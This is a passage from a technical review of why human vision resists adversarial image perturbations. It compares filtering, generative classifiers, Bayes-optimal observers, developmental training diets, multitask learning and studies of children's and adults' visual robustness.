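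A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.763 and an adversarially trained one 0.817 on a similarity scale where higher means closer to the macaque. For ResNet-18, the scores were 0.771 and 0.790, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated measurements. Both adversarially trained networks still had many units that preferred the finest stripes. Kong and colleagues suggest that the visual system resists tiny perturbations partly by not encoding fine detail.

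They also measured how much of a system's activity goes to fine detail. They ranked patterns of activity across neurons by their variance over natural images. If the variance of the nth pattern falls as n^−α, the hundredth pattern has a hundredth of the first pattern's variance when α = 1, and a tenth when α = 0.5. Later patterns tend to carry finer detail, so a small α gives fine detail more influence. According to a theory by Carsen Stringer and colleagues, an α below 1 lets tiny changes in the image cause very large changes in the response. In macaque V1, α is about 1. It was higher in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, but still well below 1.

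These comparisons don't show which way the causation runs. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) changed the spectrum directly by penalising departures from α = 1 during training. On handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer became significantly more robust to single-step and 40-step attacks without training on perturbed images, though it remained far less robust than networks with the best defences.

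In deeper networks, the team flattened the spectrum of a middle layer, so that every pattern of activity varied equally. This made the networks more fragile, and in one of the two designs, restoring the spectrum of the last layer did not make them robust again. That fits the idea that early stages matter. But the single-layer network also spread its activity over more patterns than its control did, so discarding detail can't fully explain its robustness.

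### Robust features and peripheral vision

In peripheral vision, people seem to perceive something like local texture, with the parts present but their exact arrangement uncertain. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether adversarially trained networks discard similar information. Starting from noise, they generated images that produced nearly the same activity in a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a photograph did. They made a second set with a standard ResNet-50 and a third with an established texture model of peripheral vision.

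Twelve people kept their eyes on a central point while images appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from it. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three images shown in succession. In the other, they matched an image at the centre to one of two in the periphery. People could almost always tell the standard network's images from the original photographs, at any distance. Their performance with the adversarially trained network's images declined to near chance at slightly over 30 degrees from the centre of gaze, and it declined similarly with the texture model's images.

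Those declines are similar partly because Harrington and Deza had adjusted the texture model until its images were about as distorted as the adversarially trained network's. The standard network's images looked nothing like the photographs, so they were a weak baseline. None of the images was an adversarial attack, and participants didn't have to name objects. The results suggest that the adversarially trained network and peripheral vision tolerate similar distortions, but they don't explain why people resist perturbations they can look at directly.

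Harrington and Deza propose that people learn to recognise objects in both central and peripheral vision, because the same object falls sometimes on the centre of the eye and sometimes on the periphery as they look around. Peripheral vision would then act as a "natural visual regularizer" that discourages reliance on detail available only at the centre. This resembles Vuyyuru and colleagues' speculation about uneven sampling, and could explain why people still resist perturbations when they look straight at an image.

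### Where filtering and priors meet

Filtering is incomplete. Sites in monkey IT respond to changes that people can barely detect, and perturbations of 2 levels slightly bias people's choices. Something other than filtering must explain why the perturbations that get through have so little effect.

The part that early vision does remove may itself reflect an assumption about images. Suppose a feature varies across natural images with variance S, and the visual system adds noise of variance N. The linear filter that best recovers the feature multiplies the noisy signal by

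S / (S + N).

If a coarse feature has a standard deviation of 1, a fine feature 0.01 and the noise 0.1, the filter keeps 99% of the coarse signal and 1% of the fine one. If fine features varied as much as coarse ones, the best filter would keep 99% of both at the same noise level. The filter therefore has a built-in assumption that natural images contain little fine detail, whether that assumption came from evolution or experience.

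Under this report's broad definition, such a filter is a visual prior built into anatomy. But it contains no information about particular objects, such as the shape of a banana, so evidence for it doesn't support the stronger claim that people resist perturbations because they know what objects look like. A cortical preference for coarse detail might change with practice if fine detail became useful, unlike a limit on what the eye can register.

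## Classifiers that model how images arise

Unlike a filter, a generative classifier explicitly models what each category looks like and chooses the category under which the given image is most probable. If people resist adversarial perturbations because they have this kind of model, a machine with the same model should resist them too. This approach has largely worked for handwritten digits but mostly failed for photographs. Even a perfectly accurate model of the images can leave a classifier easy to fool.

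### Recognising digits by redrawing them

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. ABS contains ten generators, each trained on examples of a different digit. A generator turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into a picture G(z). Codes near zero produce common ways of writing the digit, and codes far from zero produce unusual ones.

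ABS classifies an image x as follows:

1. Each generator tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one that best accounts for x.
2. It improves that code over 50 gradient steps.
3. Each digit c gets a score, −‖G_c(z) − x‖²/(2σ²) minus a penalty for an unusual code, where σ sets how much a mismatch counts. The highest score wins.

The first term explains why small perturbations have little effect. A change of length ε can alter the distance between x and any picture by at most ε. Suppose the best "3" is 4 away from an image and the best "8" is 7 away, with equal penalties. An attacker has to change the image by at least 1.5 before "8" becomes the better match. Schott and colleagues used this reasoning to calculate a guaranteed safe distance for each image, and these distances averaged 0.69. The attacks they tried needed a median change of 2.3.

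They ran many attacks on each classifier and counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack of that kind failed.

| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | ABS | ABS with rounded pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ℓ2 of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Any change to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

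The adversarially trained network did well only against the kind of attack used in its training. ABS resisted two of the three kinds without adversarial training. Its low score in the ℓ∞ row is less surprising given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 budget.

The last column shows a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding accounts for much of its ℓ∞ score, since an ordinary network with the same rounding scored 64%. Rounding suits digits because they are already nearly black and white, and it uses no knowledge of their shapes.

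An attacker can't easily compute gradients through ABS's search for codes, so gradient masking is a concern. Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically and also used attacks that don't need gradients. One uses only the classifier's final answer, and another, designed for ABS, moves the image towards its best reconstruction as a different digit. Under the ℓ2 budget, these two attacks left 83% and 85% of images correctly classified, reassuringly close to the 83% left by the best attack with estimated gradients. By contrast, the adversarially trained network classified at least 88% of images correctly under every gradient attack but only 37% under the attack that uses final answers.

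The perturbations that fooled ABS often made sense to people, because the perturbed images looked partway between two digits. The priors account predicts this for an observer who knows what digits look like.

### The same approach on photographs

A preliminary version of ABS classified only 54% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used a more powerful kind of generative classifier, which computes an exact probability for every image. Their best version reached 99.3% accuracy on digits and 84.0% on CIFAR-10. Without extra training to tell the categories apart, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.8%.

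Training a model to assign high probability to real images does little to make it distinguish categories. Describing a CIFAR-10 photograph takes over 10,000 bits, at about 3.5 bits per value, and knowing which of the ten categories it belongs to can save at most 3.3 of them. As a result, the difference between a cat photograph's probability under "cat" and under "dog" is small compared with how much probabilities normally vary between photographs.

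Fetaya and colleagues let their classifiers reject any image with too low a probability, so the attacker had to change the label while keeping the image probable. One attack started from a real image of the wrong category and moved it towards the original, staying among the images the classifier accepted. It succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 within an ℓ2 budget of 0.13, or about 0.6 brightness levels per value, but it never succeeded on digits.

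Even the digit classifiers didn't resist perturbations the way people do. A gradient attack with a budget of 1.5 changed the label of nearly every digit. The classifiers' only protection was that they usually rejected the perturbed images as improbable, and 14% to 17% of the attacks still got past them. A person shown a perturbed 3 still sees a 3 instead of rejecting the image.

To find out why photographs were so much harder, the team blended pairs of images from different categories. Blends of two digits were usually improbable, as they should be, but blends of two photographs were slightly more probable on average than the photographs themselves. Every blend from 1,179 pairs passed the threshold that rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one category to another without producing an image that the classifier would reject.

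The team then replaced the black backgrounds of the digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier still recognised 98% of the digits, but it now accepted blends as readily as the CIFAR-10 classifier did. A photograph contains much that its category doesn't determine, such as the background, and when a model must account for every pixel, nearly all its modelling goes into such details. This, rather than any difficulty in recognising photographs, explains why the classifiers accept blends.

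A person's knowledge of dogs presumably doesn't give equal weight to every blade of grass behind the dog. These failures are therefore stronger evidence against this way of training a generative model than against the idea that knowledge of objects protects people.

But a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily be safe either. Fetaya and colleagues prove that a model can match the true distribution almost perfectly and still allow attacks that it cannot detect. Their proof uses the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, a ball of radius 1 has only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of a ball of radius 1.01.

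For example, suppose that one cat image in a million falls inside the inner ball and the rest fall in the thin shell around it, while one dog image in a billion falls inside the inner ball and the rest are far away. If cats and dogs are equally common, an image in the inner ball is 1,000 times as likely to be a cat. A model that has the correct distribution for dogs but spreads cats evenly over the larger ball misplaces only about one cat in a million. Yet it places almost no cats in the inner ball, so it gives odds of about 19,000 to 1 for "dog" there. An attacker can move nearly any cat image into the inner ball with a change of at most 0.01, and the model will assign the perturbed image a higher probability than the original.

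### Text-to-image models as classifiers

Programs that generate pictures from captions can also classify pictures. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image with the help of a caption. To classify a photograph, a researcher adds noise to it and runs the model to remove the noise under each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". The label comes from the caption that gives the smallest error, averaged over many random draws of noise.

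Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested text-to-image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024). According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, these classifiers relied on shape much as people do, were nearly as accurate as people on unfamiliar kinds of images, and made errors that closely matched people's. This suggests that the poor results on CIFAR-10 don't apply to every generative model of photographs. However, text-to-image models also learn from different data than standard networks, including captions, so their generative design may not be the only reason they behave more like people.

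None of those three measures tests accuracy under attack. A diffusion classifier might resist faint perturbations simply because the added noise masks them, which would be closer to filtering than to knowledge of objects. The denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker could try to exploit its gradients.

### A correct model that is easy to fool

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) shows that even a classifier based on the true distribution of images can be arbitrarily vulnerable. An example with two features shows how correct knowledge of that distribution can cause this vulnerability.

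Suppose a coarse feature a averages +1 in dogs and −1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fine feature b averages +0.02 in dogs and −0.02 in cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. The features vary independently, both follow bell curves, and the two animals are equally common. The log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of how many times more probable "dog" is than "cat", are then

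2 · 1 · a/0.5² + 2 · 0.02 · b/0.005² = 8a + 1600b.

For a typical dog, this gives 8 + 32 = 40. An attacker who shifts b by 0.04 leaves the coarse feature unchanged but reduces the total to 8 − 32 = −24, which classifies the image as "cat" with very high confidence.

An observer who wrongly believes that b has a standard deviation of 0.05 gives b a weight of 16 instead of 1,600, so the same attack has little effect.

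| | Correct belief about b | Belief that b is ten times as variable |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for a typical dog | 40 | 8.3 |
| Log-odds after the attack | −24 | 7.7 |
| Errors on clean images | about 4 in a million | 1.9% |
| Accuracy when every image is attacked | 0.4% | 97.3% |

The second observer is far more robust because its model of the world is less accurate. The observer is protected by its distrust of fine regularities, and would lose that protection if it knew more about dogs and cats, including exactly how reliable b is.

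Real photographs seem to contain features like b. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) studied CIFAR-10 and similar datasets and found directions in which images vary very little. These directions help ordinary classifiers, but robust ones can't use them.

An observer can distrust b without holding a false belief about it. If the observer knows the true spread of b but has receptors that add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best weight for b is 15.8, almost the same as in the second column. As with the noise-limited filter described earlier, a person who ignores b might be sensibly allowing for noise in their own receptors.

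Robustness also depends on how large the differences between categories are. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) proves that a reversible transformation of the images doesn't change the lowest possible error rate on clean images, but can change the lowest possible error rate under attack. For example, if b were 50 times as large in the world, with averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, dogs and cats would be as easy to tell apart as before, but the same shift of 0.04 would only lower the log-odds from 40 to 38.7.

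One objection is that the optimal classifier in this example makes no mistake. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that if the optimal classifier's labels define the true categories, and the data cover the whole space of possible images, then adversarial examples can't exist. Among unperturbed images, one with a = 1 and b = −0.02 is much more likely to be a cat. The label "cat" is wrong only because the attacker has broken the usual link between b and the category.

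An observer who expects such interference should classify differently from one who doesn't. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best classifiers under attack for two or three categories with bell-curve distributions. These classifiers lose some accuracy on clean images, and lose more when one category is much more common than another. A prior that makes people robust would therefore have to include both what the categories look like and which patterns are likely to be unreliable.

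### When the optimal classifier is robust but networks are not

Richardson and Weiss identify a strong asymmetry between the categories as a cause of vulnerability, different from the one in the example. Suppose a fine pattern averages zero in both categories but has a standard deviation of 0.001 in one and 1 in the other. An image from the first category becomes more probable under the second once the pattern reaches about 0.004. If the categories are equally variable in their least variable directions and are far enough apart, the optimal boundary lies well away from both.

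To test this on realistic images, Richardson and Weiss fitted a statistical model to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from the model. They therefore knew the true distribution and could calculate the optimal classifier. For telling male from female faces, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 0.9 when the categories were asymmetric and 3.3 when they were symmetric. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible in these images, and changes of about 3 were easy to see.

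The optimal classifier was robust on all 15 symmetric collections, so true knowledge of the images did give robustness there. Standard convolutional networks trained on the same images were accurate but fragile every time. For smile recognition, fooling the optimal classifier took an average change of 3.14, compared with 0.86 for the network. Using up to a million training images made no significant difference.

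A support vector machine with a radial basis function, a much older method, came close to the optimum on the smile task, where fooling it took a change of 2.23. It compares a new image with stored training examples, using a measure of similarity that falls off smoothly with distance, and its training favours a boundary far from the examples. It has an inductive bias towards smooth boundaries with wide margins, but no model of how faces arise. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 categories, it was again more robust than the networks, but its accuracy on clean photographs was 7% lower on average.

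These experiments support the priors account only in its broadest sense. An observer who knows how faces arise could avoid the network's fragile solution, but a general preference for wide margins would have much the same effect.

### Images made to divide two classifiers

An observer who shares people's knowledge of images should also agree with them about strange images, where a classifier can't rely on resemblance to its training examples. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, designed a test of this. They searched for images that one classifier confidently calls a 3 and another confidently calls a 7. If p_A(3) is the probability that classifier A gives to the presence of a 3, the controversy score of an image is the smallest of four numbers:

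p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3).

The score is high only if each classifier detects its own digit and not the other's. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score. The team kept images that scored at least 0.75.

A person's answer to a controversial stimulus has to contradict at least one of the two classifiers, so nobody needs to decide the image's true category beforehand. A large adversarial perturbation may change the true category, and a person may then agree with the classifier.

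Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present, and they could give high ratings to several digits or to none.

When two ordinary classifiers competed, the search usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people, so both classifiers were wrong. When one of the two was generative, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched the generative classifier's label. ABS predicted people's ratings best. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid that models the distribution of images as well as their labels. No classifier fully accounted for people's judgements in either experiment.

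The team tested several other explanations for ABS's success. An ordinary network trained on many non-digit images still classified meaningless patterns as digits. Giving an ordinary classifier a separate network for each digit, as ABS has, didn't help. ABS also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

Two of the nine classifiers were recurrent but were trained only to classify digits. The images made for them had more structure, but people still couldn't recognise most of them. One of these two classifiers, a capsule network, had another version that classified digits by how well it could reconstruct the image. When that version was set against ordinary classifiers, people could nearly always recognise the resulting images as digits that matched its classifications. Reconstruction evidently mattered more than recurrence for agreement with people on these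 images.

### Robust networks with different categories

When Golan and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones, people's judgments tended to agree with the adversarially trained networks. To compare robust networks with one another on larger photographs, Reznik and colleagues needed images that people could make sense of, so they searched the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs. This ensured that every controversial image contained something like an object. The eight possible categories included lions, frogs, race cars and container ships.

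Each of the four networks matched people's choices only at chance level on the images aimed at it, although people largely agreed with each other about those images. The design partly explains this result. Each image pairs two networks that favor different categories, and a person who picks one of those categories always agrees with exactly one network, so the four scores must average about 50%. The more informative finding is that no network matched people's choices much better than the others, which the design would have allowed. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

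Confusing images don't explain this, because even when all ten people who judged an image agreed, the networks it was aimed at matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. Across all the images aimed at each network, a measure that also accounted for people's and networks' confidence showed a weak match for the two convolutional networks and no significant match for the other two.

The 17 other robust networks weren't used to make the images, so they provide a fairer estimate of typical agreement. They matched people 67.3% of the time, well below the rate at which two people matched each other. They matched one another only 67.2% of the time, so robust training hadn't led them to share categories with each other either. Networks that were more accurate under attack didn't agree with people significantly more often, though with 17 networks only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

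A network can be robust without having human-like categories because adversarial training covers so little of the space of images. These networks were trained on ℓ2 changes of at most 6.1, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. A network can share enough with people that large perturbations generated from it change their answers, as in the animal experiment, even if most of its category boundaries differ from theirs.

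Networks can also differ from people in which images they treat as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image that produces the same activity in a network as a natural image does, even if it looks quite different to a person. According to Reznik and colleagues, people's ability to recognise one network's metamers closely followed other networks' ability to recognise them. Much of what a network ignores is therefore ignored by neither people nor other networks. Comparing people with a network on images made for another network would miss these differences.

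Reznik and colleagues didn't use slightly altered photographs, so they didn't test whether people resist small perturbations. All 21 networks had also learned to map images directly to labels. The digit experiments suggest that a generative classifier would agree with people more often, but nobody has reported testing this on photographs with the larger set of categories these networks use.

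## Visual experience as the source of priors

Designers build generative classifiers to model how images arise, whereas people presumably learn most of what they know about dogs and bananas by looking at them. If that knowledge makes people resist adversarial perturbations, an ordinary feedforward network should become more resistant when its training is more like a child's visual experience. Networks trained this way do improve, but the evidence that they resist attacks is much weaker than the evidence that they come to rely on shape.

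### Training a network with an infant's eyesight

Newborns see a blurred, faint world with little colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this poor start is useful. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them and used the curves to degrade a network's training images. With each pass through the training set, the simulated age rose by one, two or four months, depending on the version, and three properties of the images changed:

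- Acuity: the team blurred each image. With 20/600 vision, a person has to be 20 feet away to see what a normal adult sees from 600. This corresponds to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels on a 224-pixel image. For normal adult vision, the blur shrinks to 0.3 pixels.
- Contrast: the team split each image into waves of different widths and deleted the weak ones. The deletion threshold started high and fell with age.
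- Colour: each image was a mixture of its grey and full-colour versions, and the share of colour rose from 0% to 100%.

The contrast threshold is

T = P × β × (1 − C),

where P is the power of the strongest wave in the image, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1 (the adult level), and β is 0.0001 in two of the three main versions. At birth, the network therefore loses every wave with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. After a set age, the threshold falls faster than this formula implies. Blurring removes fine detail however strong it is, whereas the contrast step removes weak detail however coarse it is.

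All the tests used sharp, full-colour images. The network's input was no longer filtered, so any protection had to come from what the network had learned.

### Shape preference

Researchers measure shape preference with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96.

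Lu and colleagues trained the same design, ResNet-50, on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. With standard training, it scored 0.34 and classified 63.0% of ordinary photographs correctly. The version that aged fastest scored 0.70 and was slightly more accurate (65.0%). A middle version scored 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the slowest scored 0.90, within the human range.

The contrast step had the largest effect, raising the score to 0.73 on its own, whereas blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The network relied less on shape when the team shuffled the simulated ages than when the images progressed from infant to adult.

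Lu and colleagues suggest that an early reliance on overall shape may leave a lasting bias in people too. They cite a finding that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising configurations after surgery, and attribute this to the children missing part of the gradual improvement in vision. But those children also had almost no patterned vision in their first months, so missing the gradual improvement may not be the cause.

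If this account is right, the prior is partly learned and partly inborn. The network learns a bias toward shape from its images, but the fixed timetable on which vision matures determines which images it can learn from first.

### Accuracy under attack

The team then ran white-box attacks on the standard network and the middle version. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and changes every pixel value by the same amount. The fast gradient method also takes one step but makes larger changes where the gradient is steeper.

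| Attack, at its strongest setting | Standard network | Developmental training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε of 0.001 | 17% | 40% |
| Fast gradient method, ε of 0.3 | 13% | 32% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε of 0.001 | 11% | 39% |

These gains are large for a network trained without adversarial images. The network is an ordinary ResNet-50 with no unusual components for gradients to pass through, so gradient masking is less of a concern than with the recurrent networks.

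But the perturbation budgets were tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The smallest perturbations in the experiments with unlimited viewing time were eight times as large. Reznik and colleagues' adversarially trained networks withstood a budget about sixteen times the 0.001 figure on roughly half of their photographs, though under a different attack.

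Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against the white-box attacks but worse on random noise than the network with developmental training, which was about twice as accurate when the noise replaced pixels with extreme values. Lu and colleagues call the noise tests "black-box attacks" and conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly. Random noise is not an attack in the sense used here, but the comparison does show that a network can resist white-box attacks and still handle random noise poorly.

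None of this shows how the network with developmental training compares with people, who have been tested only on transfer attacks. A fairer test would give both the same perturbations of 2 to 16 levels, computed on standard networks. The network might score much higher than 39% on these, since they would not be designed to fool it.

### More photographs

Training on many more photographs has made networks better at recognising distorted images. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) compared networks trained on 1.3 million, 14 million, 940 million and 3.6 billion images. Those trained on 1.3 million typically did far worse than adults on noisy and warped pictures, while those trained on more sometimes did better than adults. Veerabadran and colleagues note that even as this gap narrows, networks make systematically different mistakes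 from people.

None of this involved adversarial attacks. More data has helped less against them, both in Richardson and Weiss's experiments with artificial faces and in Bartoldson and colleagues' projections for adversarially trained networks.

### Several tasks at once

Besides learning names for things, a child has to use vision to judge how far away a cup is and where the cup ends and the table begins. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks.

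Their mathematical argument concerns an attacker who tries to spoil all the tasks at once. Each task has its own gradient. If the gradients of M tasks are independent and equally long, their average has a length proportional to 1/√M, so four tasks are half as vulnerable as one. Related tasks gain less. If the correlation between every pair of gradients is ρ, Mao and colleagues' formula simplifies to

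√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M).

With ρ at 0.5, four tasks are 79% as vulnerable as one, and no number of tasks can bring this below 71%.

In the experiments on people, however, the attacker needs to change only the name that people give the object. The theory does not predict any protection against an attack on a single task, because the attacker can ignore the other tasks' gradients. Any benefit would have to come from the features the network learns while training on several tasks.

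The team tested this with networks that share their early layers between tasks and have separate later layers for each task. On street scenes, the main task was segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The score measures how well the labelled regions overlap with the true ones. A 100-step attack with a budget of 4 levels cut the single-task network's score from 48.6 to 10.2. Adding a second training task raised the score under attack by only about 1.2 points.

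Mao and colleagues trained networks on indoor scenes, one for each of the 110 ways to pair a main task with a second task from a set of 11. The second task made the main one more robust in 90 cases, and the average improvement across all pairs was 10.2% relative to training on the main task alone. Some tasks concerned three-dimensional structure. Learning to estimate each point's depth improved segmentation under attack by 44.6%, and learning the direction each surface faces improved it by 24.5%.

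The 44.6% gain is small in absolute terms, raising the score from 13.4 to about 19. Using a second measure of depth, the straight-line distance to each point, improved segmentation by only 11.6%. The two measures carry almost the same information, so results for single pairs probably depend a good deal on the details of training.

Extra tasks also helped adversarially trained networks, though the effect was modest, raising segmentation scores under attack by up to 2.4 points. None of the tasks was naming objects. Mao and colleagues' networks also never compare their answers to different tasks, whereas a person inclined to say "crocodile" might notice that the object still had the depth and outline of a bunch of bananas.

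### A child's own view

Photographs from the internet differ from a child's experience in other ways. Children see continuous video from their own height, and they touch and turn what they look at. According to Huber and colleagues, head-camera recordings show that toddlers see a few objects extremely often and most others rarely.

Studies that trained networks on head-camera video disagree about how much networks can learn from it. Huber and colleagues cite one that found powerful high-level representations, and another that estimated a network would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people at recognising objects. They also describe a network that learned from touch as well as vision and became less sensitive to changes in viewpoint. These findings concern recognition, not resistance to adversarial attack. Lu and colleagues suggest combining head-camera video with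 their developmental schedule, which would bring both the content and the clarity of the network's input closer to a child's visual experience.

### How early children become robust

If people's robustness came from the quantity of their experience alone, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and pointed to one of 16 categories. One experiment replaced up to 35% of the pixels with black or white dots, and another warped the pictures.

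Four- to six-year-olds made more mistakes than adults even on clean pictures, but distortion reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in both groups. Much of the difference on clean pictures came from a few categories. Adults recognised 97% of the clocks and the youngest children 36%, but the children recognised aeroplanes almost as well as the adults did.

The team then estimated how much the children had seen. A five-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 79 million seconds. At 2.56 fixations per second, the rate that Huber and colleagues used for this age group, that makes about 200 million views. But successive views are often nearly identical, and counting one new image per minute reduces the total to 1.3 million.

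Networks needed more images than people to become similarly robust. The most robust network matched 13- to 15-year-olds only after processing 7.2 billion images, counting repeats, while the teenagers had seen about 779 million, even if every fixation counts as a new image. The amounts were closer in another comparison, where a network trained on 14 million different images was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old, if each waking second counts as one image for the child.

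Huber and colleagues conclude that children don't become robust just by seeing many distorted images. They offer three other explanations: better data, inborn inductive biases, and replay, in which the brain generates extra training images from memory during sleep or imagination. The results can't show which explanation is right, because even the youngest participants had already had four years of visual experience. Their near-adult robustness could come from an inborn bias or from fast learning on good data.

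*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* complicates the priors account. It tested young children on two-tone images, which reduce pictures to patches of black and white and are hard to interpret without a cue to what they show. Even with a cue, four- and five-year-olds tended to match local outlines. When asked to find a hat, many chose a hat-like shape in the wrong place. Yet children of about the same age in Huber and colleagues' study coped with noise almost as well as adults in relative terms. Tolerance of distortion therefore doesn't seem to depend on a mature ability to reinterpret an image using knowledge of what it shows, though the two studies used different children and very different tasks.

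Huber and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations. Adversarially trained networks perform differently on random dots than on adversarial perturbations, so we can't assume that a child who copes with the dots would also resist the perturbations.

### Adults who can't use a visible feature

People might ignore non-robust features because they can't see them or because they give them little weight. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) studied features that people could see.

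Participants learned to sort artificial figures into five categories, with feedback after every training trial. Each figure was made of coloured patches grouped into five bars, and the arrangement of the bars determined its shape. In four experiments, a second feature also predicted the category: the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average patch size or the colour of the whole figure. In the critical versions, shape predicted the category on 80% of the training trials, and the other feature predicted it on all of them.

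A further experiment scrambled the bars so that no shape could help.

| Predictive feature | Use of the feature when shape was available | Accuracy when no shape could help |
|---|---|---|
| One patch's position and colour | None, accuracy at chance | 17.5% |
| One bar's colour | None, accuracy at chance | 21.5% |
| Average patch size | None, accuracy at chance | 52.4% |
| Colour of the whole figure | 18 of 25 people relied on it | 98.7% |

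Chance performance was 20%. In a pilot study, people could see a single patch well enough to point to its position afterwards, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the result in the first row.

These results often fit a strong shape prior, and Malhotra and colleagues interpret the first experiments that way. But the last column weakens that interpretation for the first two features. People couldn't learn these features even without a competing shape, so they would have relied on shape in the earlier experiments whether or not they had a bias towards it. They still failed when the researchers told them which feature to use, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one and offered more money. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people can't keep track of five bar colours in memory from trial to trial.

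Patch size is better evidence of a preference, because people partly learned it on its own but ignored it when shape was present. But the group without shape had 500 training trials and the other group had 300, so practice may explain some of the difference.

A third reason people might ignore a predictive pattern is therefore that they see it and have no assumption against it, but lack the capacity to learn what it means. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels could be even harder to learn than the colour of one bar. This is only an analogy, since none of the figures contained an adversarial perturbation, and a few hundred trials can't show what years of practice would do.

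Networks, by contrast, learned all four features easily and relied mainly on whichever predicted best. The researchers also took a network already trained to prefer shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained it on the new categories. This network still relied on the other feature over shape when that feature predicted better.

Malhotra and colleagues accept that people may acquire their shape preference in early childhood. If so, people retain what they have learned more firmly than these networks do. The networks of Lu and colleagues kept their shape preference as the images became sharper, but the categories stayed the same and shape remained useful throughout. Retraining one of them on Malhotra and colleagues' figures would show whether its preference is more durable.

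### Does preferring shape make a network resistant?

A tiny perturbation can barely change an object's outline, so an observer who relies on outlines should be hard to fool. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model versions that relied more on shape also resisted attacks better, and the contrast step contributed most to both.

However, that step could have caused the robustness and the preference for shape separately. It deletes weak components from the early training images, which probably include many of the faint patterns that attacks exploit. A network first trained without those patterns may learn to depend on them less, for much the same reason as the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on their robust images. It may also learn to prefer shape, because the strong components that remain carry most of the outline.

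Adversarially trained networks are evidence that resistance doesn't require a human-like preference for shape. Lu and colleagues found that the ones they tested resisted white-box attacks, even though their shape preference was weaker than that of the networks with developmental training and well below the human range.

A strong preference for shape may not make a network resistant either. Suppose a network scores "dog" against "cat" by adding 0.9 times a shape signal to 0.1 times a texture signal, where each signal runs from −1 for cat to +1 for dog. Given a cat's outline with a dog's fur, it scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and classifies the image as a cat, so it prefers shape. But if an attacker can flip the shape signal by adding faint edges to thousands of pixels, the network will classify an ordinary cat as a dog. Resistance depends on how much the pixels must change to move either signal,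 which the relative weight of shape and texture doesn't measure.

The standard score also captures only part of how networks use shape. Networks trained on photographs repainted in the style of other pictures score well on it. But when Lu and colleagues hid simple shapes in natural scenes, one such network identified the shape only 14% of the time, compared with 36% for the developmentally trained network that relied most on shape. Two networks with the same score may therefore use outlines in different ways.

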